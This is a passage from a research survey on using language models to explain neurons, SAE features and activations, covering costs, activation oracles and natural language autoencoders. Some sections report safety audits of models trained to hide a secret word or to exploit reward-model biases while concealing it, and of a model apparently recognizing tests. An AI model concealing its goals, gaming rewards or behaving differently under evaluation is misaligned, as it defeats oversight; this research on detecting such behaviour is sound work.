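Agents also depend more on the model's ability than repeated sampling does, because with sampling the explainer only has to be right once in many attempts. Oikarinen and colleagues tried to run MAIA with open models of 7 to 19 billion parameters, which failed to write working code and lost track of the images. That limit has since eased, and *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a compact MAIA prompt for models that researchers run on their own machines. But the revisions by GPT-4o mini suggest that a weak explainer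 can run the agent loop and still gain little from it.

### The price of a million units

Repeated calls multiply the explainer's part of the cost formula, and the scorer's part too if every attempt gets a score. How fast the cost grows depends on whether each call starts afresh. In an agent's loop, each call usually rereads the earlier tests and results. If every call adds as much text as the first one contained, n calls use

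1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

times as many tokens as one call. Ten calls then cost 55 times as much, and a hundred cost 5,050 times as much. The table starts from the $180 that a million single calls to GPT-4o mini would cost. For a frontier model it uses the highest prices in the 2026 agent paper, which are 67 times those of GPT-4o mini. It leaves out scoring.

| Calls per unit | GPT-4o mini, separate calls | GPT-4o mini, growing history | Frontier model, separate calls | Frontier model, growing history |
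|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 | $180 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 10 | $1,800 | $9,900 | $120,000 | $660,000 |
| 100 | $18,000 | $910,000 | $1.2 million | $61 million |

Real agents should fall between the two patterns, and discounts for repeated input would lower the totals. The 2026 agent made 13 calls and used 23 times as many tokens as a single call. At frontier prices, its measured cost would rise to about $0.41 per feature, or $410,000 per million features. The paper's lower estimate for frontier models seems to assume far fewer tokens than the agent used. At the prices Oikarinen and colleagues paid, MAIA would cost between $650,000 and $1.2 million per million neurons. *AnyBottle* has MAIA conclude after 25 rounds, which limits the cost.

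Experiments also take time. The 2026 agent took 176 seconds per feature, compared with 7 seconds for a single call, so explaining a million features one after another would take more than five years. Running the subject model on the new texts is a smaller problem. Five explanations with 24 short test texts each come to perhaps 2,400 tokens per feature, or 2.4 billion tokens for a million features. For the 320-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, that would cost roughly $15,000, about as much as the original search for activating texts.

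Liu and colleagues warn that the overhead of their method may rule out using it on very large models or on every neuron in a model. Researchers could reduce the overhead by using an agent only where a first explanation scores badly. But the experts in Kim and colleagues' study found a missed pattern in only about a tenth to a sixth of the features without a good explanation, and saw only noise in the rest. If the experts were right, most of the agent's runs would be wasted on features with no pattern to find.

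Repeated sampling by a small model is much cheaper. Transluce's 25 attempts, including the scoring, cost about $23,000 per million descriptions. A single attempt by a frontier model with the same prompt, which is about 2,200 tokens long, would cost about the same at the prices in the table. Comparing the two directly on a thousand descriptions would cost less than $50, plus the price of an independent scorer.

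## Does a model that reads activations directly need to be larger than its subject?

Agents and repeated sampling both start from texts, while other methods put the activation itself into the explainer's input. The explainer in these methods is usually a copy of the subject model, so the two are the same size. Some researchers have also tried different models, including larger ones.

### Inserting an activation in place of a word

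In the simplest method, which needs no training, researchers insert a feature in place of a word in a prompt and ask the subject model what the word means. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) did this in *Self-explaining SAE features*, using Gemma 2B and SAE features from the same model. They multiplied each feature's direction by a scaling factor before inserting it.

The result depends heavily on the scaling factor. The answers contradict each other when it is too small and become empty when it is too large, as in "sequence of words used to refer to something specific". Kharlapenko and colleagues generated 32 explanations per feature at different scales and used measurements from inside Gemma to pick the best three.

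They compared these explanations with the labels on Neuronpedia and read 100 cases where the two seemed to disagree. On a lenient reading, only Gemma's explanation was right for 33 features and only Neuronpedia's label for 9. On a stricter reading, the counts were 20 and 21. GPT-3.5 wrote the Neuronpedia labels from only a few top-activating texts, so they were a weak baseline. Still, a model with 2 billion parameters matched them without any training or activating texts.

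The method has trouble with features that track spelling instead of meaning. For a feature that responds to words beginning with "Char", one answer was "a give or gift", apparently because of the word "charity".

### Training explainers on another model's features

Li, Guo and colleagues trained explainers for this task in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, with Llama 3.1 8B as the subject model. Each training example paired the direction of an SAE feature with the feature's description on Neuronpedia. The explainer received the direction in place of a word in its prompt and learned to write the description.

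They trained five explainers. Three were the subject itself, its predecessor Llama 3 8B, and a version of the subject that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. The other two were Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another company, and Llama 3.1 70B, which has about nine times as many parameters as the subject.

Llama 70B's activations have 8,192 numbers per token and the subject's have 4,096, so the larger model cannot use the subject's activations directly. For each layer of the subject, Li and colleagues added a projection, a matrix that converts the subject's 4,096 numbers into 8,192. One version of the 70B explainer started with random projections and learned them along with everything else. For a second version, they first trained the projections to predict Llama 70B's activations from the subject's on the same text.

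The explainers were trained only on features, but the tests also included full activations and activation differences, which the explainers had never seen. A full activation is the whole list of numbers at one token. An activation difference is the activation for one prompt minus the activation for another prompt that differs in one fact. The table gives simulation scores multiplied by 100. For a full activation, the simulator predicts how closely the activations at other tokens match the direction of that activation.

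| Explainer | Held-out features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five scales | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
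| Description of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The 70B model with pre-trained projections tied with the subject on held-out features but was far behind on full activations. There it scored below even the untrained subject, although the comparison favors the subject by counting the best of its five attempts. Copying the description of the most similar training feature also did better than the 70B model. The researchers updated only a small set of added weights in the 70B model, but this training method does not explain the gap, because the subject scored 50.6 when they trained it the same way.

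### Privileged access or a shared format?

Li and colleagues attribute the result to privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own internal computations more accurately than another model can. A simpler explanation is that the models use different internal formats. Two models may represent the same concept along different directions, so an outside explainer has to learn how the subject's directions correspond to its own before it can describe the subject's activations.

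The scores on activations fit the second explanation well. Pre-training the projections raised the 70B model's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8 without making the model more capable. Llama 3 8B, a different model from the subject, explained the subject equally well. Li and colleagues also measured how closely each explainer's activations match the subject's on the same text. The similarity was 97 percent for Llama 3 8B, 85 percent for the instruction-tuned model, 21 percent for Llama 70B after projection and 0.1 percent for Qwen. The explainers rank in the same order by their scores on full activations.

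The amount of training data also matters. When trained on 1,024 features per layer, under 1 percent of those available, the subject reached 89 percent of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46 percent of its own final score, which was much lower. We would expect this if Qwen had to learn a translation first. A single matrix per layer may also be too simple to translate everything, so the 70B model might catch up with a better projection or with full activations in its training data.

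Better evidence for privileged access comes from a test that doesn't involve activations. Li and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and trained explainers to predict, from the text alone, how the subject's answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B predicted its own behavior exactly in 83 percent of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task, predicted Qwen's behavior exactly in 58 percent. When Llama was the subject, Llama scored 64 percent and Qwen 57 percent. A difference in internal format cannot explain these results, because neither explainer had to read the other's activations.

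However, the advantage may arise simply because a copy of the subject that reads the question works out much the same answer and only has to report it. In another experiment, explainers predicted what would happen to the subject's output after researchers replaced some of its activations. Qwen scored 64 percent on itself, and Llama scored 54 percent on Qwen. Qwen still scored 60 percent when the researchers withheld the inserted activation, so much of its lead came from being the same model rather than from reading the activation.

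General ability also matters. Li and colleagues repeated part of the study with Gemma 2 9B as the subject, using a language model to score each description against the Neuronpedia label. Gemma's instruction-tuned version scored 57, compared with 43 for Gemma itself and 34 for Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned model was similar enough to the subject to read its features and was apparently better at putting them into words.

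Comparing the subject with Llama 70B changes both the size of the explainer and its format. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) separates the two better. In its test, Qwen models of different sizes explained the same instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so every explainer came from a different model family from the subject. The 14-billion-parameter model did best on all the measures, but the researchers found that a larger explainer was not guaranteed to be better. Size can help once an explainer has learned to translate the subject's activations, but in Li and colleagues' experiment it did not make up for a poor translation.

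### Activation oracles

The explainers above write one description of the activations they receive, while an activation oracle answers questions about them, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained an oracle for each of four subject models. Each oracle is a copy of its subject with a small set of added weights.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. After the second layer, the researchers add the subject's activation **v** to the oracle's own activation **h** at that placeholder:

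**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v** / ‖**v**‖

The bars denote a vector's length, so the added vector is always as long as the original activation. This means there is no need to search for a scaling factor each time, although later work found that adding a somewhat longer vector helps.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a subject had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. It took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on one H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama model has about nine times as many parameters, so training time grew roughly in proportion to model size. At $3 per GPU-hour, training the two oracles would cost $30 and $270. Each oracle also works on fine-tuned versions of its subject without more training.

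In one test, the subject was a version of Gemma 2 9B that gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. The word did not appear in the text, so the oracle could not have copied it. On one of the study's three secret-keeping tasks, however, a method that used no activations did better than the oracle. The researchers inserted words such as "The secret is" into the conversation and let the subject finish the sentence.

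### What later tests of oracles found

The secret-word game has short, exact answers. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tested the public Qwen3 oracles on questions with less clear-cut answers. Many of the oracles' answers were too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, their answers were confident but made up.

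Even an oracle's correct answers could be misleading. Much of its training is predicting nearby words, so it can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. An oracle can also answer from general knowledge. Both problems complicate any comparison of sizes, because a larger oracle would draw better conclusions from the same reconstructed text and could score higher without reading anything more from the activation.

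The confidence that oracles state is also not a reliable sign of when they are guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on the secret-word game. They were right on 17 to 65 percent of samples. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, gave no useful signal, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen oracle gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better.

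An oracle's accuracy can depend heavily on where in the subject the activations come from, a choice unrelated to size. The same Qwen oracle found the secret word 41 percent of the time when the researchers took activations from three-quarters of the way through the subject, and 6 percent of the time when they took them from the middle.

Some of the bad results came from the tests. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where an oracle had to say whether a subject was being sycophantic. Its accuracy was 50 percent, the same as chance, because it nearly always answered "No". But given a random case where the correct answer was "Yes" and another where it was "No", the oracle assigned "Yes" a higher probability in the first case 83 percent of the time. It had extracted useful information from the activations, but its threshold for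 answering "Yes" was too high.

Bauer and colleagues also improved the oracle without making it larger. Their main change was to the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a subject's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that could not easily be answered from the text of the first. That raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. Reading several layers at once, training on text that the subject had written and strengthening the inserted activation raised it further to 0.44. The improved oracle was less vague but still often made things up.

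Training an oracle on a model closer to its subject can make it less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid a secret word. When the subjects were trained only on the secret-word game and were willing to give hints, an oracle trained on the ordinary Qwen model named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. The rate fell to 71 percent for oracles trained on a subject with a different secret, and to 35 percent for those trained on a subject with the same secret.

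A simple classifier could detect the secret word inside the oracle even when the oracle failed to name it. The oracle probably learned to omit it because the word was present throughout training and so never helped to tell one example from another. Anyone who trains a reader on the model they suspect could cause the same failure.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits training to things researchers already know how to check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the subject. The verbalizer takes an activation **h** and writes a text *z* of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation.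 Training reduces the average squared error between the two:

loss = average of ‖**h** − reconstruction(*z*)‖²

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

This loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people. Training could produce a code that only the two copies of the model can decode, and some early runs ended in garbled text while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for texts that led to good reconstructions and penalized it for drifting too far from its starting point. Rewording the finished explanations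 or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8. It rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Words may or may not be able to express the part that remains unexplained. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent team reports an FVE of 0.7 for a Qwen model, using a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic's recipe.

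Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The autoencoder for Opus, the most capable of the three models, had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of five tests of whether its explanations contained known facts. The researchers warn against treating this as a comparison of sizes, since the training budgets and settings differed.

### What autoencoders found in audits

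An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the other language long before the model wrote in it, often as the user's supposed native language. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not, and they found some. They did not have to think of the right question first, as they would with an oracle.

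A more controlled test was an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the reward models that grade AI answers during training. It then taught the model to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why the model behaved oddly. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data, while agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

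Without the training data, an agent with the autoencoder still failed at least 85 percent of the time. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, which included those about the invented study, searching worked well and the autoencoder didn't improve results. When they could search all the training data, they mostly searched data from the later stages of training and did worse, but the autoencoder raised their success rate. The layer also mattered, since autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

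The game also shows an advantage of using a copy of the subject. The autoencoder's training text did not mention the Oxford study, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained information about the study. A larger outside model would not have that information. The disadvantage is that nobody can tell how much of an explanation came from the activation. The verbalizer might have read only "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and supplied the rest from its weights. The explanation would still be a useful lead in an audit, because the added details came from the subject.

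In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight of Qwen's own activations than when it read the text itself. Qwen's activations held information that it could not report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a larger and far more capable model, did much better than Qwen when given only the text. It was therefore the better choice for learning about the writer, though it could not show what Qwen had worked out.

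### Confabulation

The explanations contain many false statements. One explanation of a couplet about a rabbit included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another, of a passage on Korean history, included the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. People can catch such errors by checking the text, but this does not work for claims about what the model was planning.

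Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

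The reward explains why false claims can survive. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), training favors any text the reconstructor can use to reduce the error. A made-up quotation from a Korean chronicle can do that because it points the reconstructor towards activations for Korean history. The text then identifies the right activation without describing it correctly.

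*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's explanations were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple linear classifiers that read the activations directly were better at sorting them into categories. A reconstruction score can therefore be high even when the text omits or misstates something the activation contains.

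The same doubt applies to one of Anthropic's best-known findings. The explanations suggested that Claude recognized a test on 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations on Claude.ai. The share fell or stayed the same when researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts these checks as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they don't establish that "Claude believes this is a test" is the right description of that state.

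More training on the same reward does not solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. Scores on all their tests improved sharply in the first 100. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing the period of a book or the technique behind a mathematical answer. Information that helps an auditor may do little for the reconstruction, and longer training can remove it from the explanations.

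Changing the reward helped more. Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalize false ones. Doing this for only the last 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere. Doing it throughout made the explanations vague and full of hedges, since a vague claim is hard to prove false. They also let the verbalizer read 28 layers instead of one, which made it better at finding secret words that were clearest in earlier layers. All of these gains came from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

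### The cost of using a copy of the subject

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. That is about 17 times what an activation oracle for a model of this size would need, if the compute for oracles grows in proportion to the number of parameters. At $3 per GPU-hour, the reinforcement learning cost about $1,700. With the same scaling, it would cost about $20,000 for the 320-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. These figures leave out the first stage of training and any failed attempts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the whole process may be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

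Using the autoencoder costs far more than training it. The verbalizer is as large as the subject and writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing the activation at every token takes about 500 times as much computation as the subject needed to process the text. Running the example model over 2.3 billion tokens costs about $15,000, so describing every token would cost at least $7.5 million. Even for a single transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe more than about 10,000 tokens.

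One way to save money is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. Averaging 16 tokens at a time cuts the cost to about $470,000. Bazzani and Mossing found that when Qwen invented a result over a long passage, averaging within that passage made the invention easier to detect. But a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of an answer became harder to find as more tokens were averaged.

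The other way is to use a verbalizer smaller than the subject. One with 8 billion parameters would reduce the cost for the example model by a factor of 40, but it would have to learn the format of the subject's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports that a single Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned to read activations from several other models. Most of those models read their own activations better than the Qwen model did, but it remained competitive for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Those two are only two and three times its size, and nobody has shown that this works when the subject is 40 times larger.

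## Do larger models become harder to explain?

In its 2023 study, OpenAI also ran its pipeline on subject models of different sizes. Atkinson and Feucht write that explanation scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. Scores were also lower for neurons in later layers than for neurons in earlier ones.

Larger models may be harder to explain partly because they have more layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48. If neurons in later layers get lower explanation scores, GPT-2 XL will have a greater share of badly explained neurons, even if its first 12 layers score at least as well as those of GPT-2 small.

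Larger models may also be harder to explain because each neuron has more meanings, although there are more neurons to spread them over. Or their neurons may respond to subtler patterns. Paulo and colleagues point out that describing the inputs that activate a unit means approximating everything the subject has computed up to that point, which is hard if the subject is very capable. OpenAI changed the size of only one model at a time, so the explainer may also have been too weak for the larger subjects. If so, a stronger explainer should help more with large subjects than with small ones.

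The subject model's design also affects explanation scores. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that scores improved when it trained subject models with different activation functions (the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its activation).

### Evidence from image models

Studies of image models can do without an explaining model by showing people the images that activate a unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), tested 767 units from nine models. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, an older model with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers.

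People were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers had thought that larger models might be easier to interpret, because they could give each concept its own unit. People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet. Training on 400 million images instead of one million made no practical difference.

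These models are all tiny compared with GPT-2 XL, so the result may not extend to large language models. The task was also easy, because the two new images were among those that activated the unit most and least. When the researchers chose less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of example images E. Plus signs mark strongly activating images and minus signs mark weakly activating ones. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

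p = σ(α × [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)])

where σ turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images. These scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's scores for whole models and 0.80 for single units. Chance variation in the human answers would keep even a perfect measure to about 0.82 for single units.

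The researchers applied this measure to more than 70 million units in 835 models. Using human participants instead would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

Units can become harder to interpret as a model becomes more accurate, even if the model does not grow. The researchers also saw interpretability fall as accuracy rose within single models during training, while the number of units stayed the same.

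A model's design can greatly affect how easy it is to interpret, even at a fixed size. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who helped start OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes retraining InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. After he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, he found 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

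He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. The essay is informal and uses a looser standard for "easily interpretable" than a controlled test would. The low scores of ConvNeXt and the vision transformer also count against his view that newer architectures made neurons clearer.

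### Neurons or features?

Neurons are one way to divide a model into parts. Another is to use principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image model, principal components were more complete and easier to interpret than neurons.

Paulo and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons in two language models of similar size. They counted a neuron as active on a token only if its activation was among the 32 or 256 strongest. The table gives median scores.

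| Unit | Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing | Gemma 2 9B, detection | Llama 3.1 8B, fuzzing | Llama 3.1 8B, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Neurons, top 32 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, top 256 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Features score much higher than neurons in both models. Llama's neurons score about the same as the features of an SAE with random weights, which scored 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection. Llama is the harder model to explain if the units are neurons but the easier one if they are features, so the choice of unit can reverse a ranking of subject models. This doesn't show that Llama's features are clearer in general, because the dictionaries differ in size and training.

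Depth also affects features and neurons differently. Scores for the Gemma features were lowest in the earliest layers and then stayed level through the rest of the model, whereas scores for OpenAI's neurons fell in later layers. But Atkinson and Feucht report that explanations of dictionary features in BERT, an older language model, also got worse in later layers.

Feature scores also leave out what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that larger subject models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction accuracy. If the dictionary stays the same size while the subject model grows, the average feature could remain easy to explain even as the features account for less of what the model does.

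### Why wider dictionaries can score higher

In Paulo and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, a dictionary of 131,000 features scored 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, while one of 16,000 scored 0.73 and 0.70. A wider dictionary can split a feature that mixes several patterns into features with one pattern each, which are easier to describe in a short phrase.

Yet narrower features can be harder to describe precisely. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for the word "bank", while a large one has separate features for river banks and financial banks. The explanation "the word 'bank'" is correct for the small dictionary's feature but too broad for the other two. If one random text in 200 contains the word, the explanation would still score more than 0.99 for all three features when a perfect scorer tests detection against random texts. If every non-activating text contained "bank",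 it would score only 0.5 for the two narrow features.

The selection of features may also favor the wider dictionary. Scoring requires 100 activating texts per feature, so the rarest features, which are more numerous in the wider dictionary, can't be scored from a limited sample. The wider dictionary's higher score therefore shows that its more common features are easier to tell from random text, but not that people can describe all of its concepts precisely.

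### The case for neurons in 2026

Several researchers returned to neurons in 2026 with different methods. Cammarata divides each neuron into two "neuron poles", its positive activations and its negative activations. He estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He says that OpenAI's 2023 project, which studied a model about a twentieth of the size, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

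The larger model did no worse, which suggests that size alone does not make neurons hard to explain, but the two figures come from different tools and standards. Cammarata's audits are preliminary, and he defines a single job broadly. One neuron he describes first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which he treats as extensions of a single role. He says the share also depends on how many weak activations one counts. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

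*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. This suggests that explanations can often ignore weak activations, where neurons look most polysemantic.

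They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had only one role, or had one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents ran experiments and then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using these descriptions, a model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a text would activate a neuron.

That is far above the detection scores of 0.53 to 0.59 in Paulo and colleagues' tests of neurons. However, the subject was different, the agents had more information, and the non-activating texts were random, so overly broad descriptions could still do well. A stricter test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. Switching the neuron off causes damage, and the predicted activations repaired 73 percent of what such a replacement could repair.

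testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on the texts researchers use. The author wants tests on nonsense, on malicious prompts and on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This matters for safety, since a small average rise in loss could hide a large change on unusual text.

### What a neuron writes

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have one consistent effect, because it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows program, studies these vectors.

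One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel and in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Someone who saw only those texts would struggle to find a connection. The automated description of what activates the neuron, from Choi and colleagues' project, doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this does not mean that 99 percent of neurons have only one meaning. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A companion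 piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests neurons as detectors of harmful text.

These results suggest another reason why neurons in later layers scored low in 2023. OpenAI's pipeline described only what activated a neuron, which in later layers can depend on a great deal of earlier computation. The neuron's effect may be much simpler. Paulo and colleagues similarly found that features' effects on the output were easier to explain in later layers.

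Some researchers doubt that neurons are the right units to explain. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes neurons as contributing to different features in different contexts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that only 27 neurons could be interpreted individually, while about 3,040 were entangled. The 27 neurons directed the model's processing, and the entangled ones stored knowledge. The paper suggests using SAEs to separate what the entangled neurons represent.

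*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) proposes that models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Its reasons include the residual stream's greater need for compression and the noise that superposition everywhere would cause. If this is right, researchers may need a dictionary to explain the residual stream but could explain neurons without one.

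### More neurons for each prediction

A larger model could be harder to explain even if every neuron were easy to describe, because more neurons contribute to each prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It kept only the strongest neurons at each token and counted how many each model needed to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 percent.

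| Model family | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo, 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite, 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In all four families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The group also found that Tigges and colleagues left out one expert that is always active when they calculated the share of neurons kept in their model. Including it raises the share from about 8 percent to 18 percent.

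Accounting for everything that goes into a prediction gets harder as models get larger, but the difficulty grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Explaining one particular behavior may require far fewer neurons, as Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement.

There is much less evidence that the individual units get harder to explain. OpenAI's result is the only one described here that directly compares written explanations for subject models of different sizes, and it used neurons as the units and short descriptions of their inputs as the explanations. Later work improved on it by changing the units, the descriptions or both, including in much larger models. The low scores therefore seem more likely to come from a poor choice of unit and description than from model size.

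A fairer test would apply one method to every size of a modern family such as Gemma 3, describe both what activates each neuron and what it adds, and include near misses in the scoring. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90 percent estimate with a labeling study. That study could answer much of the question if it covers models of several sizes.

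## What in a model cannot be put into words people understand?

A better choice of unit or description can make a model much easier to explain, but some limits may remain whatever researchers choose. A unit may have no short description, or its short description may rely on concepts people don't have. Even if every unit has a clear description, there may be too many for anyone to take in. A more capable explainer would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

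### How short can an accurate description be?

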